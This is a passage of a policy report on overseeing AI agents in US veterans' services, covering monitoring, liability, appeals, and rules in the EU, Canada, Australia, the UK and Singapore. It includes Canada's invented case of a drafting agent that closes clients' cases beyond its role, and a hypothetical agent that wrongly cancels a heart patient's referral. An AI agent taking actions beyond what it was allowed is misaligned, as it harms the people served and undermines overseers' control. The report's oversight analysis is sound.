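Quinn Slaven, the VA spokesperson, told Military Times that the department continuously monitors its high-impact tools and discontinues any it can't bring into compliance. The inventory doesn't include the reasons particular tools were retired, so outsiders can't tell whether monitoring has ever led the VA to discontinue one. GAO officials told the same outlet that they want evidence, not just assurances, and that agencies should measure error rates and decide in advance what level calls for correcting or retiring the system.

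For the appointment agent, the VA could watch the measures below. The triggers are examples.

| Measure | How to collect it | When to pause |
|---|---|---|
| Visits booked outside the doctor's dates | Software compares every booking with the instruction | The rate doubles after a change |
| Confirmed visits that aren't in the calendar | Software compares what the agent told the caller with the calendar | More than 1 in 1,000 |
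| Hang-ups and repeat calls | Phone records, by clinic and language | A lasting rise, overall or in one group |
| Transfers to staff | Phone records | A sudden fall that nobody can explain |
| Urgent symptoms filed as routine | Nurses review a sample of calls | The rate passes the agreed limit, or one patient comes to serious harm |
| Calendar changes with no log entry | Software counts both | Any unexplained gap |

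Transfers can fall because a new model has stopped recognising symptoms, so staff should listen to some of the calls before treating the fall as an improvement.

Drift, a gradual or sudden change in how an agent performs, shows up much sooner in common events than in rare errors. Suppose a phone line takes 10,000 calls a day and 5 per cent of callers normally ring again within two days. Chance alone would usually keep the number of repeat callers between about 455 and 545 for each day's calls. If a new model raises the rate to 6 per cent, about 600 people ring again, and the rise is visible within days. Repeat calls don't prove that the agent made mistakes, but they can help reviewers decide what to examine.

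Results on real call lines also change for other reasons, such as holidays or a flu outbreak. The fairest comparison is to send half the calls to each model during the same week, if the vendor can run both. Otherwise, the VA can chart each measure by model version, if the log records the version.

Pausing one action will often be enough, but a gap in the log justifies a wider pause, because staff can't judge or reverse changes they can't see. Chris Macinkowicz of the Veterans of Foreign Wars asked for checks on agents' accuracy "a month down, six months down, a year down". A phone line whose model never changes still needs those checks, because the callers and the clinic's rules will change.

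### Who may look?

| Who | What they can get | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| The agency | Its own records, and the vendor's logs as far as the contract allows | It is judging its own work |
| Inspector general | By law, the department's records; can subpoena documents from companies | Can't recover what nobody kept |
| GAO | By law, agencies' records; can sue an agency that refuses | Can recommend changes but not order them |
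| Congress | Hearings, requests and subpoenas | A subpoena usually needs the majority's support, and disputes can last years |
| Paid auditors | Whatever their contract and the vendor's contract allow | The client sets the scope and may keep the report private |
| Researchers | Inventories, requests for records, and voluntary agreements | No general right to test the agent or see patients' data |
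| The press | The same public sources, plus interviews and leaks | Can seldom check a story against the full logs |

GAO's oversight has limits. In September 2025, GAO told a House subcommittee that the VA had not yet carried out its recommendation to update the department's AI inventory (*Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges*).

Researchers and reporters rely heavily on the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for agency records but exempts personal details, trade secrets and some internal discussions. The ACLU (2025), a civil-liberties group, has published VA emails in which officials discuss using AI for a claims backlog in CHAMPVA, which covers health care for some veterans' families. The VA removed names and parts of the discussion, and what remains shows little about how the idea would work. Logs kept on a vendor's platform would probably be even harder to obtain.

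Agencies have good reasons not to publish every record. A complete log can contain a caller's voice, diagnosis and address, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls such a log a "high-value target". Removing names may not be enough, since a rare illness and a small town can identify a patient. GAO found that, as of January, OMB's guidance fully addressed only two of ten privacy challenges that experts had identified in agencies' use of AI. Publishing the agency's exact instructions to the agent could also help someone write a letter that misleads the agent.

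None of these reasons applies to totals. Each month, the VA could publish how many calls its agents took, how many calls it checked, the number of errors of each kind, the dates of model changes, and any pauses. It could leave out figures for clinics so small that a number might identify someone. An error count reveals no code, though vendors may worry about bad headlines. Approved researchers could study transcripts on the VA's computers without taking copies. The inspector general and GAO need the full logs and instructions, because totals can't show whether the agent read the doctor's instruction before it booked the visit.

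## Who is answerable for a wrong action, and how is it put right?

Suppose a VA doctor refers a veteran with chest pain to a private heart specialist, and an AI agent checks whether the VA will pay. The eligibility database stores the veteran's surname without its hyphen, so the agent's search finds nothing. The agent marks the veteran ineligible, cancels the referral and sends a text message saying so. The veteran believes it, and seven weeks pass before a clerk notices the mistake during an unrelated call. By then the veteran has had a heart attack that an earlier visit might have prevented.

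With good logs, an investigator might find three causes. The clinic's instructions to the agent did not cover an empty search. The platform's search tool returned "no record" without offering close matches. And a new model treated an empty result as a refusal, whereas the old one had asked callers to spell their names. If any one of these had been absent, the veteran would probably have seen the specialist in time, so each party can blame the others.

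| Party | What it would answer for | What it could reply |
|---|---|---|
| The official who approved the agent | Accepting a risk that better tests would have revealed | The file described an agent that looked up eligibility, not one that cancelled referrals |
| The VA | The wrong decision, and its own instructions | The vendor's tool gave a misleading result |
| The platform vendor | A poor search tool, if the contract promised a better one | The customer wrote the instructions and accepted responsibility for the output |
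| The model supplier | Its promises to the platform vendor, such as notice of a new model | It had no contract with the VA, and the new model made fewer mistakes overall |

The VA's position is the clearest because eligibility is its decision, whatever software it used. It can correct the record in minutes, but working out who must pay compensation for the heart attack is much harder.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

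In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a state must give welfare recipients notice, with detailed reasons, and a chance to argue their case in person before it stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a full hearing, because recipients could already respond in writing. How much process a person gets depends on what they stand to lose, how likely a mistake is and what extra safeguards would cost.

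These duties still apply when an agency uses a computer. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a case about Michigan's unemployment system, the Sixth Circuit appeals court stood by an earlier decision that *Goldberg* applies when software suddenly cuts off someone's benefits. But *Goldberg* protects people who already receive a benefit, and the veteran was asking for a first visit to a specialist.

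Applicants for veterans' disability compensation have some protection against decisions based on false records. In *Cushman v. Shinseki* (2009), a federal appeals court found that the VA had denied a veteran a fair hearing because his file contained an altered medical document. An AI agent's summary containing an invented fact might raise the same problem, though no court appears to have considered this.

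By law, the VA must also explain its benefits decisions in writing and list the evidence it used. A text with only the words "not eligible" would fall well short of this. A claimant usually has a year to ask for a senior reviewer, submit new evidence or appeal to a board. But if the VA treats the text as information rather than a decision, the veteran may have nothing to appeal. OMB's requirement for appeals against high-impact AI might not help either, since it applies only where appeals are "appropriate".

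### Claiming money for the harm

The main route to compensation for federal carelessness is the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The veteran must first file a claim with the VA, normally within two years, and can sue if the VA denies the claim or doesn't decide it within six months. The government owes damages if its employees were negligent and a private employer would have been liable under state law. It pays in place of the employees, whom the veteran generally can't sue for ordinary negligence at work.

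Several limits could defeat the claim:

- The Act covers negligence by government employees and excludes contractors. An AI agent is not an employee, so the veteran would have to find a person who was careless, such as whoever wrote the instructions or skipped a test.
- The government is not liable for choices that involve policy judgment. Buying the agent would probably count as one. Skipping a test that a rule specifically required probably would not, but OMB's rules leave so much to agencies that the VA could often say it had a choice.
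- The Act excludes claims that arise from misrepresentation, even when it was merely careless. The government could argue that the harm came from a false text message. The veteran would reply that it came from the cancelled referral.
- Another law keeps disputes over veterans' benefits out of the ordinary courts. In *Tunac v. United States* (2018), an appeals court allowed suits there over negligence by VA health-care employees, but not over how the VA runs its operations. An agent's mistake could fall on either side of that line.

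The VA also pays compensation, without requiring a lawsuit, when its medical care disables a veteran through carelessness or an event nobody could reasonably foresee. A veteran harmed by a wrong eligibility check would have to show that the check was part of that care.

The Supreme Court has almost entirely ruled out claims for damages that rest directly on the US Constitution unless Congress has authorised them, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

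The veteran could try suing the companies under state law, but a contractor that followed the government's precise instructions may have a defence, and a model supplier could argue that it owed no duty to a patient it knew nothing about. Vendors' standard terms do not bind the veteran, who never signed them, but they affect whether the VA can recover its costs. Salesforce's FAQ makes the customer responsible for an agent's output. Software contracts also commonly exclude indirect losses and cap the vendor's total liability, often at about a year's fees.

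No US court appears to have applied these rules to an AI agent working for a government. The veteran therefore cannot yet know whether the agent's mistake counts as the VA's negligence, or whether the model is a product its maker is liable for.

### Michigan's unemployment system

Two governments have had to undo automated decisions on a large scale. Both used software that followed fixed rules rather than AI agents, but their cases show what happens to people after a computer wrongly marks their files.

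In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, which Bridge Michigan describes as a $52 million system. The Sixth Circuit explained that MiDAS sent a questionnaire to people it had flagged for possible fraud, and classified them as having committed fraud if they chose certain answers or did not reply. Some had stopped receiving benefits long before and had no reason to check their online accounts. Some letters came back undelivered.

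The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes what happened to one man who did reply. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the hearings office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund the following June. He waited almost ten months for the agency to read what he had sent and admit, in September 2015, that he had been entitled to his benefits. It later returned the money.

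In August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency stopped letting the software decide fraud cases alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that a first review overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings, or 93 per cent. The agency then finished checking every unappealed fraud finding from the period. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports that it reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings the computer had made alone. It also reversed 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had passed to an investigator, so human checks had left many errors in place.

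Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, puts the number of people wrongly accused of fraud at about 40,000. Most had been overpaid, according to the agency, but had not meant to cheat. The distinction mattered because a fraud finding brought heavy penalties. The agency refunded $20.8 million, but this could not undo all the harm, since Carr reports that people had meanwhile lost homes and cars or gone bankrupt.

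A judge approved a $20 million settlement for these further losses only in 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). Only about 3,000 people shared it. Michigan gives people six months to bring such claims, so the case excluded the many people from whom the state had first taken money before 9 March 2015, the State of Michigan (2022) explained. The settlement also depended on a ruling by Michigan's highest court that the state could owe damages for violating its own constitution, and a veteran suing the VA could not use that ruling.

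Hardly anyone answered for the failure in court. In a separate federal case, a judge refused to let the claimants sue as a group. The Sixth Circuit called MiDAS "difficult to defend as a matter of policy", but ruled that two supervisors were immune because no earlier case had clearly made their conduct unlawful. The four remaining claimants had not lost money until months or years after their notices, and could have appealed in between. One judge dissented and would have let a jury decide.

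The contractors fared worse at first. FAST Enterprises, which built MiDAS, said it had followed the state's directions and that the system was not a "person" anyone could sue. CSG Government Solutions, the consultant, said the state had made the decisions. In its *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan declined to end the case on these grounds. CSG had recommended spreading a worker's earnings evenly over time when better information was missing, and FAST had agreed to make the notices comply with the law. A jury could therefore find that both had helped cause the harm, even though the state had the final say.

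The contractors settled in January 2024, so no jury decided the case (Muyskens, 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit*). A veteran could not simply bring the same claim, because the federal law the claimants used covers people acting under state authority, and the VA is a federal agency. A model supplier is also further from the harm than FAST, which configured the software for Michigan.

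### Australia's Robodebt

From July 2015 Australia's government compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records. The tax records often covered a whole year, but benefits depended on income in each fortnight, so the software spread the income evenly across the year's fortnights. Someone who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and then lost the job appeared to have earned A$500 every fortnight, including those spent out of work. Unless people could explain the difference, the government demanded money back.

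Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them (Federal Court of Australia, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, 2026). Tribunals repeatedly rejected the scheme's averaging method in individual cases, and government lawyers had advised that it was unlawful, but the scheme ran until November 2019. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected to the debts.

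In 2020 the government decided to cancel the debts. By June 2021 it had refunded A$707.9 million, and it agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle a class action, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The judge considered the negligence claims weak. He saw little evidence that officials had known the scheme was unlawful and thought a blunder was more likely.

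Then a royal commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, uncovered material that the court had not seen. The claimants reopened the settlement and added a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly misused their powers. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million. SBS reported that about 125,000 people will share it. After the company that funded the lawsuit takes A$35 million, they will receive roughly A$3,500 each on average. The two settlements and the refunds total about A$1.34 billion, nearly twice what the government had collected.

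The payments are still not finished. Claimants could choose a fixed sum or an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the fixed payments should arrive between October 2026 and March 2027, but the assessed payments won't start until mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (March 2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled another department while it was preparing the proposal for ministers, and the other had misled the ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The NACC did not refer either for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

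### A remedy that starts with the error

Both governments treated silence as evidence against people and made them disprove what a computer had inferred. An AI agent does the same if it marks someone "ineligible" because a search returned nothing. Both governments also took years to compensate people, partly because the courts had to settle who was at fault. An agency can avoid much of this delay by correcting the mistake before it argues about blame.

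**Agencies should tell people when an agent has acted.** If the veteran's text had said that software found no record under that spelling of the name, the veteran would probably have spotted the problem at once. People will stop reading such notices if they come with every reminder, so the VA could reserve them for refusals, cancellations and closed referrals.

People affected by a wrong action should be able to reach a person quickly. That person must be able to see the original records and change the result, on the same day if treatment is at stake. A protest should also pause the action automatically. Bauserman's did not, and the state took his refund while his case was still open. For the veteran, the pause would keep the referral and the place in the specialist's queue until someone had checked.

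The VA should reverse an error without requiring proof of fault. The clerk should only have to establish that the veteran is eligible, and the VA and its vendor can use the logs later to decide who pays. Some ineligible people would see a specialist at public expense in the meantime. That seems acceptable when the alternative is leaving a heart patient untreated, but less so for a large cash payment that the VA might never get back.

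Reversing a wrong action won't compensate a patient who had a heart attack because of it. The Robodebt settlement suggests offering a modest fixed payment for ordinary delays and an individual assessment for serious harm, since fixed payments arrive much sooner but may be far too small for the worst cases. The VA can correct records and rebook visits now, but it would probably need authority from Congress to pay people without proof of negligence.

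When the VA confirms one error, it should look for every other veteran whom the agent marked ineligible after an empty search. If the logs showed 800 such cases and each took ten minutes to check, one clerk could finish in about 17 working days. The agency would then contact the people affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

This last step is harder with an agent than it was with the fixed rules in Michigan and Australia, because an agent might ask one caller to spell a name and refuse the next caller. The VA would have to search for the circumstances in which the error could occur, then check each case, including some that the agent seems to have handled well. This variation could also make it harder for victims to sue as a group.

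### Do individual appeals miss systematic errors?

Michigan's figures suggest that appeals miss most wrong findings. Of 67,739 fraud findings, only 4,955, about 7 per cent, had ended in an appeal. About 44,000 of the rest were wrong, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017). If the agency had corrected only the findings that people appealed, nearly all of those 44,000 would have stood.

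Under Robodebt, by contrast, people did appeal and some won, but each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the government kept using the method for everyone else. A better appeals process would have helped those who used it but would not have stopped the scheme.

Appeals are still useful because they bring out facts missing from the agency's files, and people can use them even when the agency refuses to admit a wider problem. Their results can also be a warning sign. In the year to September 2016, Michigan's administrative judges reversed or changed 41 per cent of the agency's decisions. Appealed cases aren't typical, but that rate was a good reason to look further.

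Appeals are more likely to reveal a pattern of errors when more people file them. If an agent wrongly refuses 1,000 veterans and 7 per cent appeal, the VA would have about 70 cases in which to find a pattern. At the 0.2 per cent rate that families alleged in their lawsuit against UnitedHealth, it would have two, and different reviewers might handle them. The VA would therefore also need to recheck a random sample of unchallenged refusals.

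Someone also has to check whether wrong decisions share a cause. Reviewers could record why each decision was wrong, and a second reversal for the same reason could automatically start a search for similar cases. The VA should not let the managers who run the agent decide whether to search, because they would be looking for evidence of their own mistake. It could also send every reversal to the inspector general and stop the agent from issuing the kind of refusal in question until the search is finished. Clerks would have to handle those cases in the meantime, and some veterans would wait longer for an answer.

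## How do other governments' rules differ from those of the United States?

In the United States, an agency's duties depend mostly on whether an agent's output is "a principal basis" for a decision. Canada's rules apply even when software only summarises a file for the official who decides. The European Union lists high-risk uses in law, but public bodies won't have to meet most of the duties until December 2027. The United Kingdom, Australia and Singapore rely more on guidance.

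| | When a risk assessment is due | Who approves | What the public can see | What an affected person can demand | Do the rules name agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Before use, if high-impact | An agency official who accepts the risk | A yearly list of AI uses | Human review and an appeal, where "appropriate" | Not in the main memo |
| European Union, from December 2027 | Before first use, if high-risk | No outside body for benefits software; a regulator receives the assessment | A database entry with a summary | To know that AI was used, and an explanation of its role | Only in a list of codes |
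| Canada | Before launch | Depends on the impact level | The assessment and an expert review | Reasons for a refusal, and a way to challenge it | In an advisory guide |
| United Kingdom | Before risky use of personal data | The public body | A record of each tool, for central departments | Human review of important decisions made by software alone | In security advice |
| Australia | Before deployment | The agency, which names an owner for each use | A yearly statement on the agency's AI | Nothing new under the AI policy | In an advisory addendum |
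| Singapore | Before deployment, as advice | The organisation using the agent | Nothing compulsory | Nothing new | Yes, throughout |

### The European Union's list of high-risk uses

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, including health care, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The high-risk category also includes software that ranks emergency calls or triages emergency patients.

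The list would therefore cover an agent that checks whether the VA will pay for a specialist, but not one that only moves appointments. An agent on a clinic's ordinary phone line might also fall outside the triage entry, even if a chemotherapy patient calls about a fever, because the line isn't an emergency service. A supplier can also argue that a listed system does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but it must still write down its reasons and register the system.

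Before using a high-risk system, a public body must assess who could be harmed and how, and set out who will oversee the system and how people can complain. It must send the result to a national regulator and register its use of the system in a public database. It must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, about as long as the US Energy Department keeps some of its electronic records, and tell people when the system helped to decide their case. Anyone harmed by the decision can ask what part the AI played.

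These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for benefits and emergency triage. Systems already in use by then come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A ministry that starts using an eligibility agent this month could therefore run it for more than three and a half years without the Act's rights assessment. It is debatable whether replacing the language model would count as a significant design change and end that grace period.

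Since August, suppliers have had to design their systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A patient who phones a clinic in Lyon therefore has a stronger claim to know that the voice is software than a veteran who phones one in Ohio.

### Who is the provider on an agent platform?

The Act puts its heaviest duties on the "provider", usually the company that sells the system. But a ministry that turns a general agent platform into an eligibility agent can become the provider itself. Under the 2026 amendments, the original vendor must then supply technical documents, disclose known limitations and failures, and give the ministry access for testing.

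The vendor can avoid having to help by clearly specifying in its terms that its product is not to be changed into a high-risk system. A ministry that makes such a change could then have a provider's duties without any right to the vendor's help. A European buyer should therefore check the terms for this restriction before signing.

The EU also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with the company that supplies its model, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. This rule applies whether or not the supplier receives government data, while GSA's contract clause may not cover a model developer that receives none.

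A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission has written model contract clauses for AI, last updated in March 2025, with one set for high-risk systems and a lighter set for the rest. The clauses commit the supplier to meeting the EU AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, logs and human oversight. They are voluntary and don't cover price, liability or intellectual property, so the buyer still has to negotiate who pays when an agent wrongly cancels a referral.

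### Canada counts software that only assists

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal departments, but not the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays child benefits. The directive covers technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests.

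According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers tools that summarise a client's information for an eligibility officer or recommend approval or refusal, but not software that checks whether someone has filled in every box on a form. VA officials say employees make the final decisions on disability claims, but that would not exempt the VA's summary tool from these rules.

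Canada's directive also covers some software that the US policy leaves out. It can apply to software that follows fixed rules if staff used judgment to write those rules, so it might well have covered the VA's burial software. The directive also applies to pilots whose results affect real clients, while OMB exempts certified pilots from its minimum practices.

A Canadian department answers a questionnaire, and the score puts the system at one of four impact levels. These range from Level I, for decisions with little or no effect, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious and often irreversible effects. The two middle levels matter most for an eligibility agent. The requirements below predate amendments made in June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the amendments strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, so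 the current requirements are probably at least as strict.

| | Level II: moderate effects, probably short-lived | Level III: serious effects, hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final decision | Software may | A person must |
| Who approves the launch | No special approval | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| What people see beforehand | A plain notice on every service channel | The notice, and a published description of the system |
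| Staff training | Documents about the system | Documents and compulsory courses |

### The VA's agent under Canada's directive

Suppose the VA were a Canadian department, and its agent both moved appointments and checked whether the VA would pay for private care. The directive would cover the eligibility check, but probably not moving a routine visit within the dates the doctor set, because that hardly affects anyone's rights or interests.

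The VA would then have to choose a level. A clerk can restore a wrongly cancelled referral in minutes, which points to level II. But a veteran with chest pain whose care is delayed by seven weeks may have a heart attack, and that irreversible harm points to level III. The level determines whether the agent may refuse people on its own. In both countries the department assesses its own software, but Canada requires it to publish the assessment, so a veterans' group could read it and object before anyone is harmed.

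At level III, the VA would need to do the following before launch:

1. Complete the impact assessment and publish the results.
2. Consult its lawyers, and test the data and the model for unfair bias.
3. Have at least one qualified expert review the system, and publish the review or a plain summary.
4. Set up the agent so that it can suggest a refusal but an employee has to decide.
5. Write a notice for the phone line and the website, and prepare to give reasons and a way to appeal with every refusal.
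6. Train the staff and plan for days when the agent is out of service.
7. Get the deputy head's approval.

The expert may be a university researcher, a civil society group or a paid contractor. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* also recommends consulting the people affected where possible. For this agent, that could mean asking veterans with hyphenated surnames to try it.

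The contract terms could be the hardest to meet. The department must keep a copy of every released version of proprietary software and have the right to test it and bring in outside auditors. Salesforce could allow tests, but it probably could not hand over a copy of a model that belongs to OpenAI or Anthropic. The VA would have to ask a government-wide technology board for an exception or choose a model it can keep a copy of.

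A later change of model could also require a new assessment. The scope guide counts better analytical capability as a significant modification, but not routine retraining with little effect. If Salesforce rerouted the agent to a newer model, the VA would need to work out quickly which case applied.

### Canada's advice on agents

The directive was written for decisions, but an agent can do damage without making one. In May 2026, Canada added an advisory *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*. It recommends "bounded autonomy" (tight limits on an agent's data, tools and permissions) and "recoverability" (staff can stop the agent and restore what it changed).

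An invented case in the guide shows why both matter. A service agent is meant only to draft replies, but some replies automatically close the case in the ticketing system. During a busy period the agent starts closing cases, and some clients get incomplete service. The guide suggests blocking status changes, automatically pausing the agent when it attempts one, and having a tested way to reopen cases. The same safeguards would suit an agent that handles referrals.

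The guide advises a human check whenever an agent changes a record, unless the change can be shown to have little effect and be trivial to undo. Departments should also plan how to pay for these checks and manage reviewers' fatigue. Experts should occasionally do the agent's work by hand to compare results, which would also help a clinic keep staff who can take over from the agent. The guide considers agents best suited in many cases to narrow internal work, with public servants making the final decisions. A phone agent that tells veterans whether they are eligible goes well beyond such work.

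### The same agent under Australia's guidance

Australia has a compulsory policy for AI in general and advisory criteria for agents. The policy took effect on 15 December 2025, with some duties starting in June 2026 and the rest this month. According to the Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the government on technology, agencies must assess each AI use within the policy's scope before deploying it, give it an accountable owner and enter it in an internal register. Defence and the intelligence agencies are exempt.

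The Australian Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* lets an agency use the official assessment tool or its own process, as long as that process rates the risks at least as high. *Appendix A*, also from the Digital Transformation Agency, lets an agency with a general product such as Microsoft Copilot either assess every use separately or treat the whole product as one use and apply the safeguards for its riskiest part. The second option would discourage the VA from calling Agentforce ordinary office software and then using it to check eligibility. It would also burden an agent that only gives out opening hours with the same safeguards.

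The Digital Transformation Agency published the agent criteria in June 2026 in its *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*. The addendum is labelled best-practice guidance but says agencies are "expected to apply" it. To follow it, the VA would first name a person accountable for what the agent decides, including any step that relies on an outside company's tools. It would then decide whether staff approve actions or watch and intervene, and set up a way to step in before an irreversible or high-risk action, which would surely include cancelling a heart patient's referral.

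The VA would also have to plan how to explain the agent's decisions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* suggests capturing the model's step-by-step reasoning. It also covers the agent's memory. If the agent stores a note between calls that "Mr Lee prefers mornings", the VA should decide how long to keep the note, how to correct it and how to avoid applying it to Mr Lee's son.

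After these steps, the VA could launch without publishing the assessment, consulting an outside expert or telling callers that an agent checks their eligibility. The addendum sets no error rate that would prevent a launch. Its advice is more useful to engineers than Canada's directive, but it does less for veterans. Canada's AI rules would require the VA to give a refused veteran reasons and a way to appeal. Under the Australian rules, those would have to come from other laws.

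### British records and Singapore's framework

The UK government's *AI Playbook*, guidance published in February 2025, sets out ten principles for public bodies, including meaningful human control. Central departments must also publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. A phone agent would need a record even if it made no decisions. The record describes the tool's purpose, supplier, risks and human oversight.

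British data protection law gives people rights when software alone makes a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect. They can ask for information, put their case, contest the result and have a person review it. These rights are weaker when an official takes a meaningful part in the decision, even if the official started from a bad summary.

The National Health Service in England has more demanding rules for health software. Two compulsory safety standards require the supplier and the health body each to have a clinician responsible for safety, a hazard log and a written safety case. The standards would probably cover an AI receptionist such as Emma, since a misunderstood call can delay care. US policy doesn't require a clinician to sign a safety case for a scheduling agent.

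Singapore published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, build in technical controls and help users act responsibly. It is voluntary, so a patient could not rely on it to challenge a refused appointment, but whoever sets up an agent for the VA could use it as a checklist.

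### Do agencies follow the rules?

The EU's duties for high-risk AI are the strictest rules here, but they have the shortest record because they have not started. Preparations have gone badly. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October, shows that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that would help suppliers comply. They published the first one, on quality management, only in October 2026. Some countries were also late setting up their regulators. Once the duties start, each country will decide how far its regulators may fine public bodies.

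Canada's directive has applied to new systems since April 2020, but the government didn't publish its first register of AI systems until November 2025. Officials assembled it from impact assessments, answers to Parliament, information requests and other existing sources. They call it an early version with basic content. Their use of other sources suggests that departments' impact assessments didn't give a full picture of AI in government, although the register also includes tools that the directive doesn't cover.

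The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the responsible minister, lists AI systems for recalculating unemployment insurance claims, finding possible abuse of old-age benefits and processing routine immigration cases. It gives no error rates for them.

In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 transparency records by January 2025, almost a year after the government made them compulsory. Departments have published more since. NHS England also warned in June 2025 that staff were widely using AI note-taking tools that did not meet its standards, and a compulsory safety case does not protect patients whose doctors download tools without one.

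Australian agencies must publish a statement on their use of AI and update it every year, according to the ACS (2025), a professional body for technology workers. Practice can be slow to follow. The statement from the Department of Social Services, which sets welfare policy, shows that in January 2026 the department was still developing a process for assessing its uses of AI, with a target of 1 December. ANU Cybernetics, at the Australian National University, reproduced the statement and labelled parts of it "template language". After Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, the department should be able to describe its safeguards in its own words.

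Although its rules are looser, the United States does comparatively well on disclosure. Its agencies' yearly lists have gaps, but they contain thousands of entries, so a reader can at least find out that a tool exists. The totals aren't directly comparable with Britain's because the British records cover a narrower set of tools in more detail.

### The case for lighter rules

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates and places excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo considers the July amendments largely cosmetic and says they only bought time. The European Union accepted part of the complaint when it amended the law, acknowledging that delays with standards and regulators had made compliance more burdensome than expected. It also softened a duty to train staff in AI, partly because of the cost to small companies.

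The duties also burden public bodies. A small town that wants an agent to sort housing applications may have no one who can write a rights assessment, and its residents will wait longer while it looks for a consultant. Letting the town reuse its data-protection assessment is sensible because it saves work and the affected people lose nothing. But postponing all the duties will leave people without the protection for 16 months, and unless standards improve, the town will have the same trouble in December 2027.

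Advice can also keep up with the technology better than legislation can. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. Five years later, the amended law mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes describing what outside assessors are qualified to examine. Benefits software doesn't need an outside assessor. Singapore, Canada and Australia all published practical advice on agents in the first half of 2026. An official who wants to know whether an agent should be able to close a case will learn more from the Canadian guide than from the AI Act.

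But an official with a deadline can ignore advice. Canada's directive suggests a reasonable way to divide advice from binding rules. It exempts chatbots that only point people to government websites, and its requirements become stricter as the possible harm grows. An agent that gives out a clinic's opening hours needs little more than good advice and a quick test. If an agent could tell a patient with chest pain that the government won't pay for care, somebody outside the project should have the power to delay its launch, and only a binding rule can give them that power.
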